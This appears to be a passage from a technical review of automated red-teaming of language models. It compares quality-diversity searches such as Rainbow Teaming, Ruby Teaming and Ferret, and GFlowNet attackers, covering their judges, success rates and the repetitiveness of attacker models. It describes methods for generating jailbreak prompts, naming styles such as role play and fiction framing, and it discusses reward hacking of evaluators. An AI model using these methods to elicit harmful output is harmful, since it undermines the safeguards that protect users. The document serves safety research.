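PAIR, which Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses a language model to rewrite attacks, but it refines a prompt for one harmful behavior at a time and has no archive. Samvelyan and colleagues compared it with Rainbow Teaming on JailbreakBench, which includes 100 specific harmful behaviors. They replaced Rainbow Teaming's ten broad risk categories with these behaviors and kept the ten attack styles, which gave 1,000 prompts.

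One version of PAIR used the same language model as Rainbow Teaming's mutator and produced 2,000 prompts, or 20 per behavior. Results for another version, based on the Mixtral model, came from the creators of JailbreakBench. Samvelyan and colleagues generated four replies to each prompt and counted the prompt as successful if a classifier found any of them harmful. They reasoned that real users can also ask repeatedly.

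| Classifier | PAIR with Mixtral | PAIR with Rainbow Teaming's mutator | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench's classifier | 4 behaviors; number of prompts not given | 1 prompt, 1 behavior | 8 prompts, 7 behaviors |
| Llama Guard | not given | 14 prompts, 11 behaviors | 66 prompts, 41 behaviors |

Rainbow Teaming found more successful prompts and covered more behaviors under both classifiers. Its prompts were also more varied, with a self-BLEU score of 0.51, compared with 0.74 for PAIR with the same mutator. Self-BLEU measures how much the prompts in a set overlap, so a lower score means more variety. Some difference is expected because Rainbow Teaming requests ten styles for each behavior.

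Llama Guard counted 66 of Rainbow Teaming's prompts as successful, but JailbreakBench's own classifier counted only eight. The comparison method had one success under JailbreakBench's classifier. With so few successes, the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

Even 66 successes is only 6.6% of the 1,000 prompts, far below the 92% or more in the main experiments. On JailbreakBench, a reply had to match one particular behavior to count, whereas in the main experiments any unsafe reply, or any reply that violated a broad risk category, could count. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less likely to produce a prompt for a specific behavior, which they consider an advantage because it makes the method less useful to malicious users.

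The comparison also doesn't establish which method is more efficient. PAIR produced twice as many prompts, but a finished Rainbow Teaming archive contains only the prompts selected during a longer search. Measuring efficiency would require giving both methods the same number of queries to the target or the same computing time.

### Computing costs

Each iteration requires seven calls to language models: two to the mutator, one to the target and four to the judge. This makes 14,000 calls over 2,000 iterations, and each call processes a batch of prompts. In their discussion of costs, Samvelyan and colleagues give a batch size of 16 for most experiments, but they list 32 in the settings for the safety experiments. A run therefore produces 32,000 or 64,000 candidate attacks, an average of 320 or 640 per cell.

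The Rainbow Teaming researchers had access to between 128 and 256 A100s, chips widely used for AI at the time. A run typically took about two days, though they often shortened this by using more machines. They say the method requires substantial computation but consider it competitive with paying people to write attacks.

Four of the seven calls in each iteration go to the judge. If one comparison were as reliable as four, an iteration would need only four calls, 43% fewer. *RainbowPlus* (2025), a later variant of the method, criticizes the repeated comparisons as inefficient. Testers can also save attacks from earlier stages of the search, which Samvelyan and colleagues estimate could make the final collection about ten times as large.

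### Ruby Teaming: a memory for the mutator

Rainbow Teaming discards an attack when it finds a better one for the same cell. The mutator receives the current parent but no record of how earlier attacks in the destination cell performed. Toh and colleagues thought this history could help the mutator write better attacks, so they added a memory to each cell. They call the memory a third dimension of the archive, though it adds history to the existing cells and doesn't define new kinds of attack.

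When a child wins its cell, another language model reads the child and the target's reply and writes a short critique of how effective the attack was in that risk category. The cell's memory stores the prompt with its critique and drops the oldest entry when full. It holds three entries in the main experiment. The next time the search chooses that cell, the mutator first rewrites the parent for the risk category without using the memory. It then receives the stored prompts and critiques when it rewrites for the attack style. Only winners enter the memory, so the mutator isn't told which attempts failed.

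Toh and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama 2-chat 7B, with 11 risk categories and the same ten attack styles. Mistral 7B served as mutator, judge and critic, and Llama Guard 2, a newer version of the classifier, evaluated the attacks. After 3,000 iterations, Ruby Teaming had an ASR of 74%, compared with 54% for their version of Rainbow Teaming. Rainbow Teaming improved quickly at first and then leveled off, reaching about 52% by iteration 2,000.

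In an archive of 110 cells, these rates correspond to 81 and 59 working attacks. More than half of the 22 additional attacks came from two risk categories. Specialized advice, such as medical or legal advice, went from none to seven working attacks out of ten, and privacy went from three to nine. Five categories had no gain, including child sexual exploitation, where neither method found a working attack. The memory seems to have helped mainly in a few categories where the search had found few or no working attacks without it, though it could not help where the search never found a success.

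Toh and colleagues also report that Ruby Teaming's results were more diverse. One of their measures is Shannon's evenness index:

$$\text{SEI} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{S} \frac{n_i}{N}\ln\frac{n_i}{N}}{\ln S}$$

Here $S$ is the number of risk categories, $n_i$ is the number of successful attacks in category $i$, and $N$ is the total number of successful attacks. The index is 1 when every category has the same number of successful attacks and 0 when one category has them all. Ruby Teaming scored 0.95 and Rainbow Teaming 0.89. Simpson's diversity index, the chance that two successful attacks drawn at random (with replacement) come from different categories, was 0.90 for Ruby Teaming and 0.87 for Rainbow Teaming. Its maximum with 11 categories is about 0.91.

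These gains add little to the difference in ASR. Each risk category has only ten cells, so once the easy categories are nearly full, further successes must come from the weaker ones, which makes the distribution more even. An archive in which all 110 attacks worked would have perfect evenness, and its score would be the same if every attack had nearly the same wording, because neither index depends on the text.

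It is also hard to tell how much of the gain in ASR comes from the memory. The mutator receives both earlier prompts and critiques, and Toh and colleagues don't test them separately. They do test different memory sizes, and after 1,000 iterations, memories of two, three and four entries gave an ASR of 62%, 65% and 49%. The drop of 16 percentage points from three entries to four is surprisingly large. A small model may handle a longer history poorly, but results may also vary considerably from run to run, and the paper reports no spread across repeated runs.

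Toh and colleagues say they could not precisely reproduce the original Rainbow Teaming results. They attribute this mainly to their mutator, which had a tenth as many parameters as the original. Their experiment also used different risk categories, a different classifier and fewer candidate attacks (about 30,000). The 54% is therefore a baseline for judging Ruby Teaming with a small mutator, not evidence against the original 92%. Ruby Teaming's memory might help less when the mutator is already capable.

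The memory changes the examples the mutator reads, but the model and its instructions stay the same throughout the search. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on Rainbow Teaming, argues that this fixed mutator limits what the search can find. It proposes refining the mutation instructions during the search and using several language models as mutators.

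## Scoring attacks and assigning them to cells

An archive depends on measuring how serious a failure each candidate causes (its fitness) and which cell it belongs in. An error in fitness can give a cell to a weak attack, and an error in placement can put a good attack in the wrong cell or fill a cell that should be empty. Both errors matter more in a search than in an ordinary test, because the search tries thousands of candidates and keeps those with the best results, including some that are good by mistake.

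### Comparing replies or scoring them

Rainbow Teaming's judge compares replies in pairs. Language models can favor a reply for its position, such as being first, regardless of its content, so the search presents each pair four times, twice in each order. If the judge always chose the first reply, the votes would split two to two and the child would have no majority.

Samvelyan and colleagues prefer comparisons to scores partly because earlier research found that language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one. Also, once an attack scores 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, no child can beat it, so its cell stops changing even if far more harmful replies are possible.

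They tested this choice on Llama 2-chat 7B with a variant that had no judge. A child replaced the attack in its cell whenever Llama Guard gave the target's reply to the child a higher probability of being unsafe. This variant had a higher ASR than the standard method when Llama Guard evaluated the archive, but a lower one when GPT-4 did. Samvelyan and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. They also considered the variant's prompts lower in quality. Its archive rarely changed once Llama Guard's scores approached 1, while the version with a judge continued to replace attacks. They plot these results as curves but don't report the numbers.

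The experiment replaced comparisons with scores and, at the same time, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 judge with Llama Guard, which was also one of the two evaluators. A cleaner test would use the same model for both kinds of judging. Continued updates to a cell don't prove that its attacks are still improving. A judge that makes random errors will keep replacing attacks with others that are no better. A judge may also rank attack A above B, B above C and C above A, in which case the cell can cycle through the same three attacks.

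### The case for scores

Scores make it easy to choose among many candidates. *Ferret* (Pala, Toh and colleagues, 2025) builds on Rainbow Teaming by generating several candidates for the chosen cell in each iteration. After the target replies, a filter based on Llama Guard 2 discards candidates that don't match the requested risk category. A scoring function ranks the rest, and the best one replaces the cell's current attack if it scores higher. The system in *FERRET* (2026), which attacks models over several turns of conversation, is unrelated.

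Pala and colleagues tried several scoring functions, including Llama Guard 2, a prompted language-model judge, and a reward model they trained to rank adversarial prompts by harmfulness. The table gives the ASR for five of the six versions they compared, as judged by two evaluators.

| Version | Llama 2-chat 7B: Llama Guard 2 | Llama 2-chat 7B: GPT-4 | Llama 3-Instruct 8B: Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3-Instruct 8B: GPT-4 |
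|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 49% | 92% | 60% | 90% |
| Rainbow Teaming with category filter | 89% | 81% | 92% | 80% |
| Ferret, scored by Llama Guard 2 | 100% | 78% | 100% | 76% |
| Ferret, prompted judge | 97% | 75% | 99% | 89% |
| Ferret, reward model | 95% | 95% | 94% | 89% |

Pala and colleagues' main result is an ASR of 95% as measured with Llama Guard 2, 46 percentage points higher than Rainbow Teaming. When measured with GPT-4, the improvement on Llama 2 was three points, and on Llama 3 the reward-model version did one point worse than Rainbow Teaming. Most of the gain on Llama 2 also appeared when they added only the category filter to Rainbow Teaming. The same model served as filter and evaluator, so the setup itself produced some of that gain. The Llama Guard 2 figures are also the highest each search reached at any point in 2,000 iterations.

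When Llama Guard 2 supplied the scores, the archive had a perfect ASR according to Llama Guard 2 but only 76% to 78% according to GPT-4. This matches the pattern in Rainbow Teaming's experiment without a judge. When the reward model supplied the scores, the ASRs judged by GPT-4 were 95% and 89%. Numerical scoring can therefore produce attacks that satisfy more than one evaluator, but much depends on which model supplies the scores.

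Ferret also reached a 90% ASR in 15.2% less time than its baseline. That baseline was presumably Rainbow Teaming with the filter, since the unfiltered version never exceeded 60% as measured by Llama Guard 2.

*RainbowPlus* makes a more general argument for scores. It defines fitness as the probability that a judge labels the target's reply unsafe. Each score is independent of the others, so the judge can process many replies in parallel, and the search can compare a stored score with any number of new ones. The paper claims that the computation needed for judging therefore grows linearly, rather than quadratically, with the number of candidates.

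That claim applies to an archive like RainbowPlus's, which keeps many prompts in each cell, if a pairwise judge has to compare every candidate with every stored prompt. With one elite per cell, picking the best of $M$ candidates and the current elite takes only $M$ comparisons. Scoring still uses fewer calls, since each reply needs one and each of Rainbow Teaming's comparisons needs four, but the number of calls grows linearly with $M$ either way.

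For a fairer comparison with Rainbow Teaming, the RainbowPlus researchers also reduced their archive to the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. After 1,000 iterations, its attack success rate ranged from 66% to 97% across four target models and six sets of starting prompts, compared with 3% to 64% in their runs of Rainbow Teaming. RainbowPlus still did better in every case when they used the median-scoring prompt from each cell instead, so its lead did not come only from picking the best of many prompts.

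These results don't isolate the effect of scoring, because RainbowPlus also repeats the mutation 20 times in each iteration and builds on many more stored attacks. Its judge and final evaluator are also two sizes of the same classifier, Llama Guard 3. It ran faster against two targets and slower against the other two. A run took 4.8 hours instead of 8.8 against Qwen2.5 7B, and 8.4 hours instead of 1.2 against Gemma 2 9B.

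Later papers also use scores. *RedTWIZ* (2025) adapts the ten-by-ten archive to whole conversations and gives each one a fitness from 0 to 1. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which adds invented personas to RainbowPlus's mutations, uses GPT-4o both to write the attacks and to score them. This is convenient, but a kind of harm that the model tends to overlook may be missing from both the attacks and the scores.

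### How often judges are wrong

Samvelyan and colleagues checked their evaluators on 100 pairs of prompts and replies drawn at random from archives for two Llama 2 models, with and without a safety-focused system prompt. Four of the paper's authors labeled each reply as safe or unsafe, without knowing the mix of archives or what success rate to expect. They agreed with each other 83% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with them 81% of the time, and Llama Guard 78%. Samvelyan and colleagues concluded that both models could reasonably substitute for human evaluators.

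Chance agreement inflates percentages like these when most replies are unsafe. The human annotators labeled about 70% of the replies unsafe, and two people labeling at random at that rate would still agree 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1. Calculated from the reported averages, kappa is roughly 0.60 between humans, 0.56 between GPT-4 and humans, and 0.44 between Llama Guard and humans. GPT-4 therefore agrees with humans nearly as well as they agree with each other, but Llama Guard is further behind than the raw percentages suggest. It also labeled 77% of replies unsafe, compared with 66% for GPT-4.

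The check did not include the Llama 2 judge used to choose which attacks to keep during the search. For that judge, Samvelyan and colleagues rely on the earlier research on comparisons.

A search can also make a judge's errors more common in the archive than among all replies, because an attack that fools the judge is likely to win its cell. Rainbow Teaming's cybersecurity experiment seems to be an example. Its archive combined ten tactics from MITRE's public catalogue of cyberattack methods with ten ranges of prompt length. One language model made a preliminary analysis of each reply, and a second decided whether the reply was malicious. Both this procedure and the final evaluation came from CyberSecEval, a set of cybersecurity tests for language models.

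| Target | ASR by human experts | ASR by CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 94% | 100% |
| CodeLlama 7B Instruct | 92% | 100% |
| CodeLlama 34B Instruct | 80% | 100% |
| Llama 2-chat 70B | 80% | 100% |

CyberSecEval gave every target an ASR of 100%, while the human experts rejected between 6% and 20% of the attacks. The search had selected attacks by the same procedure that CyberSecEval used to score them, so a perfect score was close to guaranteed once the search had run long enough. The experts also counted fewer successes against the two larger models, a difference that the automatic scores did not show. The size of that difference is uncertain because the experts evaluated only one run per target, compared with three for CyberSecEval.

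### Selection by luck

Even a perfect judge can't prevent all false elites. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt may work on one attempt and not on the next. An attack's true failure rate is how often the target would fail over indefinitely many attempts, but a search can only estimate this rate from a few trials.

Suppose a search tries each attack five times and stores it if the target fails at least three times. An attack with a true failure rate of 0.2 should not qualify, but sometimes it does:

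$$P(X \geq 3) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.2^k\, 0.8^{5-k} = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 \approx 0.058$$

Here $X$ is the number of failures in five trials. If the search tries 200 such attacks, each for a different empty cell, about 12 will become false elites. With a single trial per attack, there would be about 40.

Suppose the search also finds 20 strong attacks, each with a true failure rate of 0.8. About 19 of them will qualify, so the archive will hold 31 attacks, of which 12, or nearly 40%, are weak. The share is this high even though the test misclassifies only about 6% of the candidates, because weak candidates outnumber strong ones ten to one.

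Rainbow Teaming is more exposed to this problem than the example because the target replies to each child only once and the search reuses that reply in later comparisons. The judge's four votes reduce the effect of its random errors, but they all compare the same two replies, so they can't show whether either prompt would work again. An attack that got one very harmful reply by luck keeps its cell until another child gets a reply that is judged more harmful.

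Re-evaluating elites with fresh trials corrects this problem. In the example, five new trials for each of the 31 stored attacks would leave about 18 strong attacks and, on average, fewer than one weak one. This takes 155 replies in addition to the original 1,100. The decision to keep an attack should rest on the new trials alone, because attacks were stored only if they did well in the old trials, which biases those results upward.

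Re-evaluating entries during the search takes more computation. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) do this in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, which uses QD search to find varied programs and stories. They keep three evaluations of each entry, compare entries by their median fitness, and re-evaluate 10% of the elites in every generation. Their pseudocode produces one new candidate per generation, so an archive of 100 elites would need ten re-evaluations for each new candidate. They report 590 model calls for a search of 500 evaluations, which doesn't seem to include the re-evaluations. They don't test the search without re-evaluation, so its benefit in their search is unknown.

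A tester can save money by re-evaluating only the finished archive. Five new replies for each of Rainbow Teaming's 100 elites would add less than 2% to the 32,000 or more that a run already requires. However, a final check can't recover good attacks that were replaced earlier by one that scored well by chance, because an archive with one attack per cell discards the attack it replaces. The tester may have to search those cells again.

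### Requesting a descriptor or measuring it

Assigning attacks to cells can also introduce errors. Rainbow Teaming labels each attack according to the instructions it gave the mutator. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a language model to label finished pieces of creative writing. Its method, QDAIF, generates new texts with the crossover technique of Meyerson and colleagues, then uses a language model to measure both fitness and descriptors. For fitness, it asks the model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text is a good story about the requested topic, and scores the text by the probability of one answer relative to the other. For a descriptor such as sentiment, it asks whether the text is positive or negative and uses the relative probabilities to place the text on a scale.

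Equal intervals on that scale did not match the differences that people notice, so Bradley and colleagues made the intervals narrower near the ends, which agreed better with their own reading of the texts. The choice of cell width therefore also affects coverage, even when the model's answers are reasonable.

They tried QDAIF on three kinds of writing:

- Opinions about eating vegetables and plant-based food, sorted by sentiment.
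- Short stories about a spy and a politician, sorted from romance to horror, from happy to tragic endings, or by both.
- Poems, sorted into five genres and five tones.

For the opinions and stories, "Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback" compares QDAIF with four other methods, running each five times for 2,000 iterations. One of the others evolved texts for quality alone, and another sampled new texts from a prompt with three handwritten examples. QDAIF had the highest QD-scores in every setting, but the language model that guided it also supplied the ratings used to calculate those scores.

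Bradley and colleagues therefore had people rate and label some of the texts without knowing which method had produced them. The raters were some of the paper's authors and their colleagues. On QDAIF's texts, their labels matched the model's 83% of the time and each other's 80% of the time, so the model placed texts about as consistently as a person would. But when people supplied the quality ratings and labels, QDAIF's advantage over the simplest method, a prompt with fixed examples, nearly disappeared. QDAIF had a QD-score of 0.772, compared with 0.767 for the fixed examples. The other three methods scored between 0.606 and 0.696.

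Human and model quality ratings also agreed less at the top of the scale, between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that reward hacking is the cause. Elites tend to have scores near the top, so a judge that is accurate on average may be least reliable for the texts the search keeps.

In the poetry experiment, GPT-4 rewrote a stored poem in a different genre and tone of its own choosing, then labeled the result and rated it from 1 to 10. After 200 iterations, this reached a QD-score of 130, compared with 76 for generating 200 unrelated poems, but some cells, including ones for limericks, remained empty. Bradley and colleagues then told GPT-4 which genre and tone to write, chosen at random each time, which helped it fill the missing cells. They still assigned each poem to a cell by its label rather than by the genre and tone requested.

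Like QDAIF, Ferret requests a category and then checks the result. It discards an attack that misses its requested risk category, whereas QDAIF moves a poem that misses its requested genre to another cell. Discarding keeps the labels more accurate but loses attacks that might have improved another cell. Ferret's filter checks only the risk category, so an attack stored under slang may contain no slang.

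### How wrong labels inflate coverage

When a search assigns each prompt to the cell it requested, coverage can overstate variety more the more often the mutator ignores its instructions. Suppose a search fills ten cells, one for each attack style. The mutator follows the request for seven cells, including the one for role play, but writes role plays for the other three too. Coverage is 100%, but the archive contains only seven of the ten styles.

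Pala and colleagues' results suggest that something similar happened with risk categories when they ran Rainbow Teaming on Llama 2 with a small mutator, Mistral 7B. GPT-4 labeled 90% of the replies in the violent crimes row unsafe, while Llama Guard 2 counted none as a success. For privacy, GPT-4's figure was also 90%, and Llama Guard 2's was 20%. One would expect such gaps if many attacks produced harmful replies that belonged to other categories. Once the filter removed attacks in the wrong category, Llama Guard 2's figures rose to 60% for violent crimes and 80% for privacy. So there were attacks that Llama Guard 2 accepted for these categories, but the unfiltered search had mostly stored others. Pala and colleagues note that openly available models may not understand the risk categories well enough to follow the request.

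The original Rainbow Teaming experiments show no such gap between the two evaluators. Their mutator was ten times as large, so it may have followed instructions better.

Measuring descriptors afterwards avoids this dependence on the mutator, but a classifier's occasional mistakes accumulate in the archive. Guo and colleagues sort programs by style, such as recursive or functional, with a classifier that was right for 93.5% of 200 samples they checked by hand. An equally accurate classifier for ten attack styles would mislabel about 13 of 200 role plays. If a mutator wrote only those role plays and the errors were spread evenly over the other nine styles, the mislabeled attacks would fill about seven of the nine other cells on average, since any attack can enter an empty cell. The archive would then have a coverage of nearly 80%, although every attack in it was a role play.

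Real classifiers tend to confuse similar styles, so their errors would probably fill fewer cells than this. But selection can preserve those errors. If a role play with a fitness of 0.9 is mistakenly assigned to the slang cell, it will displace a genuine slang attack with a fitness of 0.4, and later slang attacks will need a fitness above 0.9 to replace it. Wrong labels can therefore be more common among elites than among all candidates, especially in cells where genuine attacks are weak. Testers can estimate how much of the coverage is real by having people label a sample of elites without seeing the assigned cells, much as Bradley and colleagues did with their stories.

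## Why language-model attackers repeat themselves

An archive can hold only the attacks its mutator writes, however accurate the judge and the labels are. Language models tend to write a narrow range of attacks for two separate reasons. First, some rewrites are much more probable than others under the model, so it repeats them even when nothing rewards it for doing so. Second, training and selection favor whatever has worked so far, which would narrow the attacks even if every kind had been equally likely at the start.

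In most red-teaming systems, the reward and the model both narrow the range of attacks, so a tester who gets fifty role plays can't tell from the output which one caused the repetition. Removing the reward helps to separate the two causes, because any narrowing that remains must come from the model and the way the tester prompts it.

### Rewriting without a reward

Gurkan and colleagues ran this experiment on programs. They gave a model a short program and asked for one changed version, then repeated the request with each new version for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program, without using a fitness score or selection. At each step the model received only the current program.

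The programs steer a simulated agent around a grid. They are written in a small language with three control structures and a few sensor tests, directions and actions. For each program, the researchers also recorded a skeleton, in which placeholders replace the tests, directions, actions and logical operators. "If there is a wall ahead, turn left" and "if there is a hazard to the right, move forward" are different programs with the same skeleton. Counting skeletons instead of programs therefore measures new structure rather than new wording.

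The main experiment ran 150 chains with one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using every combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs. For comparison, another 150 chains used a classical mutation operator that replaces a randomly chosen part of the program with a random new part. A classical chain visited about 270 different programs and 143 skeletons. Of the language model's chains, 71% visited fewer than 100 programs and 87% visited fewer than 20 skeletons. In that 87%, more than 93% of mutations led back to a structure the chain had already visited. Gurkan and colleagues report a median of about 10 skeletons, but the median in their list of results for all 150 chains is 7.

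A chain can change the wording of a program many times while barely changing its structure. One chain visited 224 different programs with only three skeletons among them, so a tester who counted distinct texts would mistakenly consider the mutator productive. Longer programs have more places to swap one direction or test for another, so 35 of the 50 chains that began with the largest program visited at least 100 programs, compared with 9 of the other 100 chains.

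The wording of the prompts may explain part of this result. Nineteen of the 50 wordings asked for a minor change, and a model that keeps the program's structure is following that instruction. The classical operator can replace most of a program in one step, so the comparison doesn't control for the size of the change. But small changes should still add up over 300 steps if they keep producing new programs. Five of the wordings that asked for small changes each produced only four different programs from the smallest starting program, so those chains must have spent nearly all their steps revisiting the same few programs.

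### Two-step cycles in programs and prose

The model typically repeats itself by alternating between two programs. If the most probable rewrite of program A is program B, and the most probable rewrite of B is A, a model that can't see its history will keep switching between them. In one chain that Gurkan and colleagues plotted, the model briefly produced other programs, then spent most of the 300 steps alternating between two. Other chains stayed in one small group of programs for dozens of steps, then jumped to a different group and got stuck there.

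Similar cycles occur in ordinary prose. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase sentences written by people, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. They measured how closely each text resembled the one two rounds earlier. The score is 1 minus the average share of the text that must be edited to turn one version into the other, so a score of 1 means the text repeats exactly every two rounds. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. In a test on paragraphs, a text and its direct paraphrase differed by 0.68, a similarity of only 0.32.

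Raising the randomness of the output, alternating between four prompts, or alternating between four models did not break the two-step cycle. Replacing some words with synonyms after each round barely lowered the score, from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping the positions of words lowered it to 0.62. When the model also received the previous version and had to differ from both versions, the texts settled into a cycle of three. A mutator with a short memory might likewise repeat itself at longer intervals.

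In each round of this experiment, Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates and kept the most probable, which made repetition more likely. The cycle weakened when they kept a random candidate instead. A paraphrase also has to preserve meaning, whereas a mutator usually has instructions to change the risk category or attack style. The results support extending the finding about repetition from programs to prose, but they don't establish how strongly a mutator for attacks would repeat itself.

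### How far prompts and models change the result

The wording of the instruction had a large effect in the program experiment. "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" was the clear exception to the general narrowing. Gurkan and colleagues ran 30 chains with this instruction from one starting program, and the chains visited 269 programs and 140 skeletons on average, almost the same as classical mutation. With an instruction to apply a small mutation, 30 chains averaged 52 programs and 1.7 skeletons.

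A tester could hardly have predicted which wordings would work. Only five of the 50 led to more than 20 skeletons from every starting program, and all five asked for creative, exploratory or structural changes. But a different wording that also asked for a change to the existing structure never led to more than seven. From the smallest starting program, a prompt asking for "exploratory modifications" led to 142 skeletons, while one asking for "exploratory alterations", with other slight differences in wording, led to 39. Gurkan and colleagues suggest testing prompts in chains without selection before using them in a search, which would take little effort compared with a full run.

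They also compared five models, running two of them both with and without reasoning (extra text that a model generates before its answer), for seven settings in total. Claude Sonnet 4 visited as few as six programs, all with the same skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning visited up to 301 programs, counting the starting one, and 225 skeletons, more than a typical classical chain. Reasoning increased variety in both models that were run with and without it. The models ranked largely the same across four prompt wordings, so a better prompt may not make a repetitive model more varied.

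This comparison is weak evidence about particular models because each combination of model and wording had only one chain, and a single chain can be unrepresentative. With the exploratory instruction, the main experiment's run from the same starting program reached 86 skeletons, far below the later average of 140. The study also didn't include any developer's largest model.

The study by Gurkan and colleagues is direct evidence about language models as mutation operators, but it applies to prose attacks only by analogy. All the programs were small and written in one restricted language, which models have seen far less of than Python or English. Gurkan and colleagues also never ran the programs, so they can't say whether programs with the same skeleton behaved alike. Swapping "left" for "right" could change everything an agent does, just as a new risk category can turn an old role play into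 a different failure.

### Pressure to repeat what succeeds

Training an attacker for success narrows its attacks further, in a different way. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares several outputs for the same request. The attackers became much more successful but settled on a narrow set of framings. Tava tried to reproduce this loss of variety with a different opponent for the attacker and a simpler reward.

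In Tava's setup, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. GRPO turns their rewards $r_i$ (1 for success, 0 for failure) into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

$\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the 16 attacks and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If one attack in 16 succeeds, $\bar{r}$ is 0.0625 and $\sigma_r$ is about 0.24, so the success has an advantage of 3.9 and each failure has −0.26. The attacker then writes more attacks like the successful one, and when those succeed, training makes similar attacks more probable still.

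If all 16 attempts succeed, every advantage is zero. An attacker that has found one reliable framing for a request therefore gets no further signal from that request, so the reward does not push it towards a second framing.

In each of Tava's three runs, the attacker lost more than a third of its original variety, measured only among attacks written for the same request. Without this restriction, an attacker that applied one template to many topics would appear varied. Across the 24 updates of each run, variety and success were strongly negatively correlated (between −0.84 and −0.91), although both also changed steadily over training.

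The three runs started from the same model but ended with different mixtures of strategies. In one, 79% of successful attacks presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical. In another, that strategy accounted for 32%, and three other strategies accounted for 17% to 30% each. This difference suggests that early successes, and not just the model's initial preferences, partly determine which strategy training reinforces. However, the strategy labels came from an automatic comparison of embeddings, and nobody checked them by hand.

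These attacks again differed more in wording than in approach. In the run dominated by fiction and hypotheticals, only 21% of Tava's attacks were near-duplicates, so a filter that removed near-duplicates would have left most of the repetition in strategy.

Making the word choice more random did not solve the problem either. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried a bonus for unpredictable word choice, which increased variety slightly but was difficult to tune. Another method kept the word choice from becoming too predictable but did not change the dominant strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding strategies that differ from earlier ones, or training with several instructions, but they tested neither.

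### Remedies without a grid

A novelty reward adds a bonus for attacks that differ from earlier ones. Its effect depends on how the designer measures difference and weights the bonus. The attacker repeats itself if the weight is too small and writes unusual prompts that fail if the weight is too large.

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) change the goal of training instead. An ordinary attacker learns to maximize its expected reward, while a GFlowNet learns to write each prompt $y$ with a probability proportional to its reward:

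$$\pi(y) = \frac{R(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} R(y')$$

If only three attacks existed, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would sample them 37.5%, 33.3% and 29.2% of the time.

The difficulty is $Z$, the total reward of every possible prompt, which nobody can calculate. The usual method learns an estimate of $Z$ during training, and a poor estimate makes training unstable. *Stable-GFlowNet* avoids the estimate by comparing two prompts at a time:

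$$\mathcal{L}(y_1, y_2) = \left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} - \log\frac{R(y_1)}{R(y_2)}\right]^2$$

The loss is zero when the ratio of the two probabilities equals the ratio of the two rewards, so $Z$ cancels out and a prompt with twice the reward should be twice as probable. The method ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since the difference may be noise. It also gives no reward to prompts that contain too many improbable words. Without such a constraint, training collapsed into gibberish that the toxicity classifier scored as mildly harmful, and the attacker found no successful attacks.

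The attacker and target were both small models with 1.5 billion parameters. For each method, the researchers generated 1,024 prompts, grouped the successful ones by embedding similarity, and counted each group as one unique attack. The table gives averages over three trials.

| Method | Unique attacks | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 3 | 92% |
| PPO with novelty reward | 4 | 37% |
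| Earlier GFlowNet | 18 | 94% |
| *Stable-GFlowNet* | 134 | 93% |

The novelty reward reduced successes by more than half and barely increased variety. However, this was a rival's version of the method, and the method's inventors might have tuned it better. The earlier GFlowNet also improves greatly with a simple addition, the new filter against improbable words. With the filter, it found 67 unique attacks in a separate test. The pairwise loss raised this to 108, and ignoring nearly equal pairs raised it to 121.

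The same test hints that the model's preferences limit variety. The researchers replaced the filter with a common alternative, which multiplies each prompt's reward by its probability under a reference model. This keeps the text fluent but also favors prompts that the reference model is already likely to produce. With the pairwise loss, the number of unique attacks fell from 108 to 20.

*Stable-GFlowNet* also reports more unique attacks than Rainbow Teaming, 134 compared with 33, but its figures for Rainbow Teaming conflict. The main results list an attack success rate of 66%, or about 677 successes in 1,024 attempts, while a later comparison of clustering methods lists only 38 successes. Rainbow Teaming's prompts also overlapped less in wording than Stable-GFlowNet's, with a self-BLEU of 0.29 compared with 0.64.

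The GFlowNet needs no grid, but during training it reuses prompts from a buffer of up to 1,000, which admits only prompts sufficiently different from those already stored. It samples prompts in proportion to their reward, so a style with more high-reward prompts appears more often. If 1,000 role plays and ten slang attacks all have the same reward, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would write a role play 99% of the time, whereas an archive with one cell for each style would store one of each.

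### What this predicts for archives

An archive should directly counter the pressure to repeat what succeeds. A very successful role play can fill the role-play cells, but it can't displace the slang attacks if the labels are right. Because the search draws parents evenly from the filled cells, role plays also can't crowd out other attacks as parents, as they could if the search kept only the 100 best attacks.

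The model's own tendencies are harder to counter. Suppose a search makes 320 attempts at a slang cell, the lower estimate of Rainbow Teaming's average. If the mutator writes a genuine slang attack 1% of the time when asked, the search has a 96% chance of getting at least one. At 0.1%, the chance is 27%. Once the search finds one, the archive can save it for use as a parent, but finding the first depends on whether instructions, examples or varied parents can steer the mutator away from its usual rewrites.

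## Whether an archive restores variety

Coverage alone can't show whether an archive makes attacks more varied, because a search can fill every cell with similarly worded prompts. A better test compares two versions of a search using a measure of variety that doesn't depend on the cells.

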